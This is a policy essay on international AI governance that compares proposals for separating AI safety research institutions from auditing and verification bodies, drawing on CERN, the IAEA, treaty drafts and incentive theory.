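# Separating research institutions from auditing institutions in international AI governance

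## The two functions and the institutions they are modelled on

Researchers, AI companies and governments have proposed many international institutions to manage the risks of advanced AI. Two functions that recur in these proposals are research into what can go wrong with AI systems and how to prevent it, and checking whether states and companies keep the rules they have agreed to. People often call a research institution of this kind a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. They call the checking institution an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

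A body that studies how to make AI safe would bring useful knowledge to auditing, because inspectors need to understand how models fail. But safety researchers often depend on developers for access to models, and in some plans they would build powerful models themselves. Both make it awkward for them to judge whether others obey the rules.

### Six activities and one rule

The field uses its terms loosely, so a single example helps to distinguish the activities. Suppose states agree to set a compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which a rule applies) at 10^26 operations. Any developer planning a training run above the threshold must declare it in advance, and must test the finished model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. The number is only an illustration, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes similar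 sample rules, which require disclosure of how much computation went into a model and regular tests for risks to international security.

Research produces knowledge about making AI safe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes in this the study of dangerous capabilities and unreliability, training methods that reduce them, and protocols for safe deployment. In the example, researchers would ask whether computation is a good proxy for danger and design the test that shows whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

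An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Running the pathogen test on the finished model and recording the score is an evaluation, regardless of who does it or why. A scientist may want the score to learn how the ability grows with model size, while an inspector may want it to decide whether the developer has met the condition for release. Much of the difficulty in separating research from auditing arises because both use evaluations.

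Before a model can pass or fail an audit, someone has to set the standard, including whether the compute threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 operations, which tests count, and what score is too high. Baker and colleagues stress that this is a separate problem from verification, since states could verify a rule perfectly and still find that it misses the danger they had in mind. It is also unclear who should set the standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, names two candidates. The first is the existing standards bodies ISO and IEC, which already run a joint subcommittee on AI. The second is the AI safety institutes, government technical bodies that study and test advanced AI, usually without power to regulate. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes a spectrum of roles for the institutes. At one end they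 supply research and advice to standards bodies, and at the other they act as standards bodies themselves.

An audit is a structured check of a developer, a model or a facility against a stated standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues describe a qualified party examining an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, with deep access to non-public information. An auditor in the example would therefore ask for more than the test score, including training records, details of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues have private auditors of companies in mind, and they grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

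Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence that a party to an agreement is complying with it. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for confirming any specific claim, such as a training compute figure.) Under an international agreement the party is usually a state, which answers for the companies on its territory, so a clean audit of one company does not settle the matter. Baker and colleagues break the task into four subgoals, which fit the example well:

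1. The declared models and their outputs came about in the way the developer described.
2. Those models have the properties that the rule requires. This is where evaluations come in.
3. Nobody used the known data centres for undeclared work.
4. Nobody is hiding other data centres, or large scattered stocks of chips, that could serve for a violation.

A state that wants to cheat will pick the weakest of the four. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the probabilities of catching a violation at each subgoal, the probability of catching a careful violator is min(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄). Take 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 as made-up values. The regime then catches the violator one time in five, and a better pathogen test that raises *p*₂ to 0.99 changes nothing. (Baker and colleagues note that the formula ignores small violations at several subgoals that add up.)

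By this arithmetic, research and auditing overlap, but only partly, because safety research as Ho and colleagues define it mainly affects *p*₂. An agency with perfect tests could still be unable to run them without exposing a company's secrets, or be unaware that a hidden model exists. Accounting for chips and searching for concealed buildings require hardware security and intelligence work, which are different fields from safety research.

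Enforcement means penalising the violator or stopping the run after verification has found a violation. Baker and colleagues separate the two functions and cite the IAEA as a precedent, since it looks for violations and refers apparent ones to states. The functions can overlap in practice, since chips with a built-in lock against forbidden uses would both verify and enforce.

### CERN and the IAEA

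Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and 25 states run the organisation today, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) restricts it to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. The article also rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. CERN builds and runs particle accelerators on a scale that no member could manage alone. A council decides the programme, with one vote for each member state. CERN does not inspect compliance with any treaty, and because it does basic physics, it is not a safety research institute. Chatham House observes in an essay on the "CERN for AI" idea that CERN has historically focused on fundamental science rather than technical standards or benchmarks.

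The phrase "CERN for AI" refers to CERN's method of pooling money and scientists around expensive shared equipment, but it doesn't specify what the equipment is for. Ho and colleagues want it for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) summarises a different plan, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, in which the joint laboratory would train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

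The IAEA has a broader mandate than the slogan "IAEA for AI" suggests. Under its 1956 Statute, it promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy, supports research, sets safety standards and ensures, "so far as it is able", that its assistance serves no military purpose. The slogan refers to safeguards, the agency's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards covered more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024, by the IAEA's own count. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

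The agency cannot enter a country by force. Under the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body of member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials, but it leaves harsher measures to states.

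Iran is a current example. In June 2026 the Director General told the Board that inspectors had been without access for almost a year to the declared facilities hit in the military attacks of June 2025 (IAEA, 2026). The agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the nuclear material there. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a UK government statement to the same Board, said that the agency could therefore draw no conclusion for 2025 about the previously declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The equivalent in the AI example would be a state that declares its data centres and then refuses to let inspectors in. An auditing agency could report that it does not know what is going on inside, but other states would have to decide how to respond.

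### An early map of the functions

Ho and colleagues, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, offered an early systematic account of how such functions might fit together. They list eight functions in two groups of four. They spread the first group, "Science and Technology Research, Development and Diffusion", across three model institutions and assign all of the second, "International Rulemaking and Enforcement", to a single institution.

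| Model institution | Functions | Group | Existing bodies that Ho and colleagues compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Conduct or support AI safety research | Research, development and diffusion | CERN; ITER, the international fusion project |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Research, development and diffusion | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and similar scientific panels |
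| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop frontier AI; distribute it and enable access | Research, development and diffusion | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the Global Fund; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety norms and standards; support their implementation; monitor compliance; control inputs such as computing power | Rulemaking and enforcement | The International Civil Aviation Organization; the IAEA; the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering |

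Safety research and compliance monitoring thus belong to different groups and different institutions. The IAEA appears twice as a model, once for its oversight and once for its fuel bank, which fits its mixed charter. Ho and colleagues are more tentative about monitoring than about the Governance Organization's other work, saying that it would "possibly" monitor compliance. The monitoring they describe ranges in intrusiveness from self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres.

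They give no explicit reason for putting research and monitoring in separate institutions, but their chart of functions against objectives suggests one. Safety research gets a "maybe" for ensuring safe development and use, and a "no" for the other three objectives. Monitoring gets its only firm "yes" for managing geopolitical risk, where states are tempted to undercut one another's commitments. On this reading, research is meant to make systems reliable, while monitoring is mainly for states that do not trust each other, so the two may well need different members and staff.

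The definitions separate the two functions less clearly than the chart does. Ho and colleagues define safety research to include "understanding and evaluating" dangerous characteristics of AI systems, and monitoring compliance to include conducting "audits/evaluations" and issuing certifications or licences. The pathogen test from the example would fall under both.

A short section of the paper discusses combining functions. It calls the Commission and the Safety Project an obvious pairing, since either body could both summarise the science and contribute to it. It adds that the Frontier AI Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway and could grow into a leading Safety Project. The section therefore pairs research with scientific consensus-building and with frontier development, but not with monitoring.

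That omission matters little, because the section is a single paragraph and Ho and colleagues never argue that researchers and monitors must stay apart. The one link they mention is that AI systems from the Collaborative might help to monitor compliance with AI regulations, which would make a developer of frontier models a supplier of inspection tools. They also state that they do not claim their grouping is the most promising one. They were writing when the British government's AI taskforce was still a proposal, before anyone had gained experience of testing frontier models for a government through a national safety institute. Their paper is good evidence of how the two functions first came to be placed in separate categories, but weak evidence that they should be separated.

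### Three degrees of separation

Proposals that speak of "separate" institutions can mean quite different arrangements, and the differences show up when researchers and inspectors disagree.

Separate organisations each have their own founding agreement, governing board, budget and head, as CERN and the IAEA do. In the example, the research body would design and publish the pathogen test, and the auditing agency would decide whether to adopt it and what to conclude from the result. Researchers who thought the agency had misread a score could object publicly but could not change the finding.

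A weaker form of separation puts the two functions in separate organs of one organisation. Researchers and inspectors work in different departments under different chiefs, but answer to the same director and board. The IAEA comes close to this. A deputy director general heads its Department of Safeguards, as Xinhua reports, and the Statute has inspectors examine the agency's own operations, but everyone involved works under one Director General. In an organisation like this, a dispute over the pathogen test would go to the director, who also has to find the money for both departments.

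In the third arrangement, one body does both research and auditing without separating them internally. The people who designed the test would also run it on the developer's model and announce whether the developer had broken the rule. A national safety institute would fit this arrangement if it gained the power to license models and gave that work to its existing research teams.

These degrees describe who can direct, fund or overrule whom, not how much information the two sides share. Two departments in one building may have strict rules against sharing files, and two organisations with separate charters may exchange data and staff every week. In Belfield's plan the joint laboratory and the agency are separate institutions, but they would have to deal with each other at every release because the laboratory would share its models with the outside world only under the agency's supervision.

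## How AI proposals divide research from auditing

Belfield's plan connects the laboratory to the agency without giving a reason for keeping the two apart. Most other plans also propose separate research and auditing bodies, or give both jobs to one agency, without discussing that choice. They focus instead on questions such as how low the compute threshold should be or whether China would join. When they do defend a boundary between institutions, it is usually a different one, such as that between scientists and politicians. The labels can also mislead, since some agencies with research in their mandate would do very little of it themselves.

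### A laboratory beside an inspectorate

In 2023 the signatories of an open letter called on governments to ratify an international treaty to stop an unchecked rise in AI capabilities while keeping the benefits. They asked for two institutions. A "CERN for AI Safety" would pool money and expertise for safety research and give countries a place to develop safe AI together. A Compliance Commission would monitor whether the parties complied with the treaty. The signatories also asked for compute thresholds that come down as algorithms improve, and wide access to models within safe limits, so that countries have less reason to race.

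The letter's list of core components gives each institution one sentence. It does not specify who would set the thresholds, whether the laboratory would advise the Commission, or who would design something like the pathogen test. It also does not explain why there should be two bodies. The split probably comes from the CERN label, since a plan modelled on CERN needs a separate body for inspections.

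Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, one of the plans that *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews, also has a laboratory and a commission, and it sets numerical limits on training compute. A Joint AI Safety Laboratory would work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Only the laboratory could train models using more than 10^23 operations, and even it could not exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Because everyone else would have to stop at a level 250 times lower, the upper limit would in practice bind only the laboratory, so whoever checks that limit would be auditing the research body.

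Belfield's first plan, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, divides the work more clearly. The International AI Agency would "primarily" monitor and verify, while the "CERN for AI" would carry out all frontier training in one facility. Countries could accumulate large amounts of computing power only if they signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices, which would be enforced through restrictions on chip imports. The summary mentions no council or court above the two institutions.

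Belfield calls the two institutions "reinforcing" and gives the example of the supervised release of models from the laboratory. They would arguably reinforce each other in a second way. If there were only one legitimate site for frontier training, any large training run elsewhere would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether it was safe. They would mostly look for undeclared computation and hidden data centres. This is a decent argument for building both institutions, but it would hold just as well if one organisation ran them.

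### Five bodies under one protocol

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, split the work more finely. Writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, they proposed a broad treaty that leaves the details to later protocols, as the UN climate convention does. The protocol on AI safety would sort AI systems into four tiers:

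1. Systems with negligible risk to global safety need no common rules.
2. Systems with manageable risk need a licence that meets common standards.
3. Systems with tolerable risk may exist only in an international joint laboratory.
4. Nobody may build systems with unacceptable risk until safety methods improve.

A council would make the political decisions, including where the tiers begin and what to do about violators. A scientific commission would assess how risky different kinds of model are, using evaluations and proxies such as training compute. An agency would write the licensing standards, accredit the national bodies that license and audit companies, and monitor whether states comply. In countries without such a body, the agency would license and audit companies itself. A laboratory would run the only facility allowed to train systems above the licensing limit and do safety research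 on behalf of the world. An adjudicator would settle disputes and recommend remedies to the council.

For the pathogen test, the commission would estimate how much danger a given score implies, and the council would decide whether that much danger is acceptable. A national auditor accredited by the agency would run the test on a company's model, and the agency would check that the state was enforcing the rules on its companies. If another state disputed the outcome, the adjudicator would hear the case. If the score put the model in the third tier, the company would have to give it up. The laboratory could build such a model only after the agency recommended it and the council agreed.

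Two of these bodies do research, and they communicate with the auditors differently. The commission advises both the council and the agency. The laboratory makes recommendations to the council, but the list of functions includes no direct channel from the laboratory to the agency. A laboratory scientist who discovered that the pathogen test was easy to fool would formally have to reach the agency's inspectors through the council, though in practice people would presumably find a quicker way.

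Cass-Beggs and colleagues give reasons for two features of their design. They want a joint laboratory because companies or countries that race each other may cut corners on safety. They also want to separate the political question of how much risk to tolerate from the question of how much risk a system poses, which they leave to the best available science. They compare this to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. When scientists disagree about an AI system, regulators would use the most conservative of the reasonable estimates.

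Neither reason explains why the laboratory and the agency should be separate. The agency has some influence over the laboratory, because the council authorises the largest models on the agency's recommendation. But the agency's listed monitoring functions cover states and firms, and the laboratory is neither. It is unclear who would check that the laboratory had trained only the models the council approved.

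The boundary between research and auditing would also move. If AI advanced slowly and safety methods improved, few or no models would have to be in the laboratory, and national licensing would cover the rest. If AI advanced quickly without reliable control, many of the most advanced systems would move to the laboratory, and even its staff would hold back from training the most powerful ones. Redrawing the tiers would shift work between the council's research body and its auditing agency, so both would have a stake in the decision.

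### Belfield's second version

In September 2024, two months after the Future of Life Institute published its summary of the first plan, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gave the agency a wider job. The agency would develop safeguards standards, monitor and inspect, and promote "research, access and benefit-sharing". Belfield calls this a dual mandate, meaning that one organisation must both promote a technology and police it. He takes the wording from Article II of the IAEA's Statute, replacing atomic energy with frontier AI.

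The agency would do less research than this suggests. Belfield's examples of what it would promote are skills training, computing infrastructure for countries that lack it, and joint priorities for projects that use AI for public goods. The caption to his diagram of the three tasks mentions access and benefit-sharing but not research. He expects the AI safety institutes to do the safety research. After evaluating a generation of frontier models, they would branch out and perhaps specialise. One might study interpretability (how models work internally) while another studied whether models help people with dangerous biology.

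Frontier training remains outside the agency, as in the first plan, but a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies would do it instead of the international "CERN for AI". The other change is that the agency gains a duty to promote AI.

Belfield's discussion of the agency does not mention the earlier version, but it suggests explanations, including one for the mandate. He complains that critics of an "IAEA for AI" in 2023 had no substantive proposal to respond to, and he sets out to supply one. Following the real IAEA closely, including its promotional duties, is a natural way to do that.

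Belfield probably proposes an allied training project rather than a worldwide laboratory because of China. He thinks that even the agency would probably consist of US allies without China, because of general antagonism between the two powers, Chinese objections to American controls on chip exports, and American fears of espionage. These reasons would apply with more force to a laboratory where both countries' scientists trained the world's most capable models. An allied project avoids the problem for a while, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the end of its development. He argues that the project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state, but he doesn't compare it with a worldwide laboratory. This explanation is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The Future of Life Institute also hosts Belfield's paper, so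 the grant may have paid for it. In that case, the change may simply have come from expanding a one-paragraph idea to about forty pages.

The second version is more informative than the first about how an auditing agency might come into being, and here research and auditing are hard to pull apart. Belfield describes five phases:

1. The safety institutes evaluate frontier models.
2. They set up ways to share data, methods and staff.
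3. Governments use the international AI summits to turn common practice into safeguards.
4. Monitoring begins, at first by checking that companies have published what they promised to publish.
5. Inspectors visit data centres, perhaps only to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring features on a random sample of chips.

If the institutes agree on the best steps for running an evaluation, and their governments adopt those steps at home, Belfield says this "would be a standard". Inspectors' rules would therefore be based on researchers' own practices. He also answers the objection that states disagree about how dangerous AI is by arguing that the evaluation results would provide evidence on the question. In the early phases, the same institutes would investigate the danger, develop the tests and check the companies. Belfield does not say whether or when the inspectors should separate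 from the researchers.

Under a companion treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The agency, which would have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, would therefore also make the findings that cut countries off from them.

### Plans for a halt

Some authors want to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to make it safe. Under their plans, the halt could end only after safety research succeeds, but inspectors would also monitor AI researchers.

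The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, hosts a draft treaty whose Article III creates an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. A conference of all parties, with one vote each, sets policy and adopts the budget. An Executive Council of 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, appoints the Director-General and approves challenge inspections, which other treaties use when one party suspects another of cheating. The Director-General runs a Technical Secretariat, which does the daily work.

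The Secretariat would start with seven divisions. One would track chips and safeguard their manufacture, another would verify how owners use them, and a third would be called Research Controls. None would do safety research. Compulsory contributions would fund the regular budget, while members could make voluntary contributions for research on alignment and interpretability. If money became tight, research would probably suffer before verification did. The Director-General could create a research division later, but its scientists would work under the same Director-General as the inspectors.

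*Article VIII* sets out the research that the Research Controls division would restrict, including better methods for creating frontier models, training methods that work on scattered or consumer hardware, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. A safety researcher could run into these limits by accident, for example with a technique that made a model both more obedient and more capable. Under *Article III*, the Director-General can change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the agency did its own research, the Director-General would be setting limits for the agency's own scientists, which is an argument for keeping that research elsewhere. The article itself gives no reason for its arrangement.

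Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose similar controls but put different states in charge. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China and could add other powerful states. A technical body under the council would coordinate restrictions and verification. The agreement would forbid training runs above roughly 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The largest permitted new model would use about a twentieth of the computation that went into GPT-4, which Belfield puts at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Anyone whose chips exceed the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would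 have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues justify their verification arrangements by the lack of trust between the parties. The United States and China would each want to be sure the other had no secret project, so the agreement supports each country's independent efforts to verify compliance. They therefore argue for separating shared from national verification, a division that has little to do with research.

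Their plan still depends heavily on safety research. The halt might last for decades, and one possible condition for lifting it is that the alignment field has a years-long record of solving problems. Their overview of the agreement does not assign this research to any institution. The people enforcing the agreement would deal with research mainly by checking it. They would interview researchers, hear from whistleblowers, and look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, since such methods would be evidence of forbidden research. Inspectors have to know the familiar methods well to recognise an unfamiliar one, so even an agency that does no research would need staff who follow it closely.

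*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors, would rule out superintelligence for at least twenty years. Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, described the plan's institutions in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. An agency like the IAEA would monitor stocks of computing power and make sure that countries license developers and enforce safety conditions. Countries would also monitor each other.

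Miotti's plan starts with monitoring and leaves much of the research for later. The first phase prohibits dangerous AI development, and the second builds an international system that can uphold the prohibition. Countries start building powerful AI, as a tool under human control, only in the third phase, which requires a science of intelligence that can predict a system's capabilities before anyone builds it. Miotti thinks the political agreements and institutions should come first, and that inspectors can begin by visiting sites in person rather than waiting for better technology.

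Some research is needed sooner, however. Miotti regards compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for danger, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computation. He therefore wants to test models against human remote workers, and to treat a model that outperforms them as if it had crossed the compute threshold. No formal test of this kind existed when he spoke. He wants governments to develop one, and thinks the safety institutes are a good place to start. Under his proposal, national institutes would do the measurement research and an international agency would do the monitoring. He presents this division as a practical starting point and does not argue that the two jobs must be separate.

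Miotti had earlier proposed combining research and monitoring. In 2023 he and Akash Wasil drafted a UN treaty that would create "an international organization for monitoring, enforcement, and research", as quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. In another paper that year, they proposed a separate consortium, MAGIC, to develop the models that nobody else may build. They don't seem to have had a settled view on whether research belongs with monitoring. Wasil and other colleagues later gave one reason for a close link, which is that joint research may attract technical talent to the institutions that oversee an agreement.

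### National institutes as researchers and auditors

The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* also recommends its own plan, a "conditional AI safety treaty" that relies on a network of AI safety institutes and has no joint laboratory. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold. They or other public bodies would evaluate models above it during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developers' security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computation their customers use, and governments would track chips and inspect facilities.

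The institutes would have to be convinced that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk. The plan is not quite consistent about who would pause development if they were not convinced. The abstract gives the network that authority, while the detailed recommendations have the institutes judge the risk and the states order the pause. The second arrangement is closer to what most safety institutes could do today.

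Companies, universities and the institutes themselves would do research, and the institutes would publish annual technical reports to inform the treaty's rules. A single institute could design the pathogen test, help to set the threshold, run the test and decide what the result meant. This is close to having one body do everything, except that governments would hold the power to enforce. The review makes a practical case for this arrangement without defending the combination of roles itself. The British and American institutes had already jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so states could build on existing people and methods.

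It does defend two other boundaries. Developers should not be the only auditors of their own models, because they have a conflict of interest in designing tests that might show their products to be dangerous. Public bodies should handle the audits that require the deepest access, because their staff can have security clearances, while private auditors can handle the more routine ones. Neither argument is a reason to stop a public institute from doing both research and auditing, provided it has no product to sell.

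A network of national institutes has a different weakness. The review notes that an institute may be able to run its most sensitive evaluations only on models from its own country. The American institute would then judge American models, and other countries would have to accept its results. The review suggests that an international institution might inspect data centres and developers' facilities to reduce suspicion between states, but a foreign government would still have to trust the American institute's interpretation of the pathogen test. That would be difficult even if the testers were honest, because the British institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

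The conditional treaty is stricter than the plans with a joint laboratory in one respect, since it in effect offers "no exemptions" for research bodies. An international research institute that trained a model above the threshold would face the same audits as a company. The review contains no argument for this rule, but one argument is that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when an international team builds it.

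### The designs on the scale of separation

Placing these designs on the scale from separate organisations to a single body takes some judgement, because few include a draft charter. The open letter and Belfield's first plan count as separate organisations mainly because they name two institutions and put nothing above them. The bodies in the framework convention would share one protocol and one council, which makes them more like organs of one organisation, although Cass-Beggs and colleagues would also let states adapt existing institutions that have their own charters. The superintelligence treaty is the hardest to place because its agency has separate funding for research but no separate department.

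| Design | Who does research | Who checks compliance | Who decides | Degree of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | "CERN for AI Safety" | Compliance Commission | Left open | Separate organisations |
| Belfield's first plan (Future of Life Institute) | "CERN for AI", which also trains all frontier models | International AI Agency | Left open; chip restrictions enforce the rules | Separate organisations |
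| Framework convention (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Scientific commission and joint laboratory | Agency, with accredited national auditors | Council | Separate organs under one council |
| *A Narrow Path*, as Miotti describes it (Future of Life Institute Podcast) | National institutes at first; a larger scientific programme later | Agency like the IAEA; countries also monitor each other | Participating states | Separate organisations |
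| Belfield's second plan (Belfield) | Safety institutes; the agency promotes research, and an allied partnership trains frontier models | International AI Agency | States, which withhold chips from countries without a finding of compliance | One agency for promotion and policing; separate organisation for frontier training |
| Miotti and Wasil's UN treaty (*International Agreements on AI Safety*) | The new international organisation | The same organisation | Parties to the treaty review the threshold | One organisation, internal structure unclear |
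| Superintelligence treaty (*Article III*) | Projects with voluntary funding | Technical Secretariat | Executive Council and conference of parties | One organisation with separate research money |
| US–China agreement (Scher and colleagues) | No particular institution | Technical body, plus each power's own verification | Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Research outside the verification body |
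| Conditional treaty (*International Agreements on AI Safety*) | Safety institutes, companies and universities | Safety institutes for models; private firms and possibly an international inspectorate for the rest | Institutes judge the risk; states order a pause | One body in each country for research and model audits |

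## The case for separation: conflicting incentives

Few of these plans defend separating research from auditing, but the incentives of the people who would do the work are an argument for it. Even honest inspectors could do a poor job if their colleagues had written the test, or if next year's research depended on the company under inspection.

### How a combined agency could go wrong

Suppose one international agency both designs the pathogen test and applies it. A model passes, the developer releases it, and a year later an outsider shows that the test is easy to fool. The agency must now announce that its researchers made a mistake and its inspectors relied on it, which casts doubt on every pass it has granted. Its staff would probably demand stronger evidence of the flaw than people outside the agency would. The same difficulty arises if inspectors must assess a safety technique that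 the agency's researchers recommended, and it is worst if the agency trained the model itself. Developers have the same problem when they "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

A separate auditing agency avoids this problem only if it can reject the research body's test. If nobody on its staff can judge the test, the agency will adopt it, mistakes included. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of companies to define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the ones the company picked, and inspectors would need the same freedom to depart from the research body's choices.

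A combined agency would also need the goodwill of the developers it inspects. Safety researchers want access to frontier models and information about how they were trained, and they now mostly get both by agreement with developers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, says its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate". When developers share non-public information, according to Brundage and colleagues, they usually do so under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Such terms are workable for research but not for inspection. If one director runs both, the director knows that a harsh inspection finding may soon lead the developer to end an experiment. A treaty could reduce this pressure by giving researchers a legal right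 of access to the models, though a resentful developer could still comply slowly and unhelpfully.

Research may also crowd out inspection because research successes are easier to see. A research department can point to a new test or to a training method that developers have adopted. An inspectorate succeeds when states don't cheat, and a year with no reported violations looks much the same whether the inspectors deterred cheating, missed it or had nothing to find. A director who has to defend the budget every year would be tempted to move staff into research.

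Auditing could also crowd out research in a combined agency. Inspections are easy to count, and the IAEA publishes annual totals, while safety research may produce nothing for a long time. If governments funded the agency by the number of inspections, research would suffer, and so would slower kinds of inspection, such as the search for a hidden data centre.

An agency that finds a violation might also lose a research partner. If its inspectors discovered an undeclared training run in a member state that supplies a fifth of its scientists and many of its chips, its staff would have a reason to call the run a misunderstanding and settle the matter privately. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) describes an arrangement that could help. Public enterprises often answer to two ministries. A spending ministry is fairly lenient with the firm, but it must hand control to a tougher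 finance ministry if the firm runs a large deficit. The prospect of the handover makes the firm behave better. Similarly, a research body could stay on friendly terms with a state while a separate agency dealt with violations. The analogy is loose, since a deficit is much easier to observe than an undeclared training run.

Separation would only partly protect the research. Many of the same governments would sit on both boards, and a state angered by the auditing agency's findings could leave the research body. A combined agency would have an advantage because it could suspend a violator from the research programme, much as the IAEA can cut off its assistance. Two separate organisations could agree to impose the same penalty, but the researchers would then have to give up a partner because of another organisation's finding.

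### Independence from developers and from research

Most writing on the independence of AI auditors is about independence from developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between industry and auditing. They base this on the poor record of companies that audit themselves in other industries. That record is weak evidence about a public agency with no product to sell.

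An auditor can be independent of developers without being separate from research. A government safety institute that both studies and tests developers' models, but takes no money from them, is one example. Conversely, a private firm that only audits still depends on developers if it lives on fees from the companies it audits. Splitting an international agency in two would not change how audits are funded or how much control developers have over access. Funding needs a separate remedy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund. This would make assessors less dependent on any single company, although the industry would still be paying. Compulsory contributions from states would reduce that dependence further, and they could fund a combined agency as easily as a separate one.

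The case for separation is strongest when the research body trains frontier models. The laboratory in Belfield's first plan would be a developer, so every argument for keeping auditors independent of developers would apply to it. For a research body that only studies models made by others, the case has to rest on the conflicts described above, and strict separation could do some damage. For example, a waiting period before the research body's staff could join the auditing agency would keep out many of the agency's most natural recruits.

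### Pay and measurement

Economists have studied a more general form of the crowding-out problem. In the model of Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a principal wants an agent to do several tasks. Here the principal would be the governments that pay for an agency, and the agent would be its staff. The agent divides effort among the tasks at a private cost, and the principal sees only a noisy measure of the results. Since the agent dislikes risk, tying pay to a noisy measure is expensive. For tasks that do not affect one another, the best reward per unit of measured performance is

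α = *B* / (1 + ρ*c*σ²)

where *B* is the value to the principal of a little more effort, ρ is the agent's aversion to risk, *c* is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Take *B* = 1 and *c* = 1. A perfectly measured task then earns a reward of 1, and a task with ρσ² = 2/3 earns 0.6.

If an agent's tasks compete for attention, rewarding one draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of teachers who, when their pay depends on test scores, may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity. The harder the neglected task is to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that when many small tasks are divided between two identical workers, each task should go to only one worker, with the hardest tasks to measure going to one and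 the easiest to the other. The principal can then strongly reward the worker with the easily measured tasks without causing neglect of the rest.

This result supports separation if governments can measure one of research and auditing much better than the other. It assumes that attention is perfectly interchangeable between tasks, that measurement errors are unrelated, and that the principal can group tasks freely. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model caricatures how real jobs come about and leaves out tasks that help each other. Taken literally, the model might not separate research from auditing, because some auditing tasks are easy to measure, such as counting declared chips, and others are hard to measure, such as looking for concealed data centres. It might group chip counting with test writing, and the search for hidden sites with long-term safety research.

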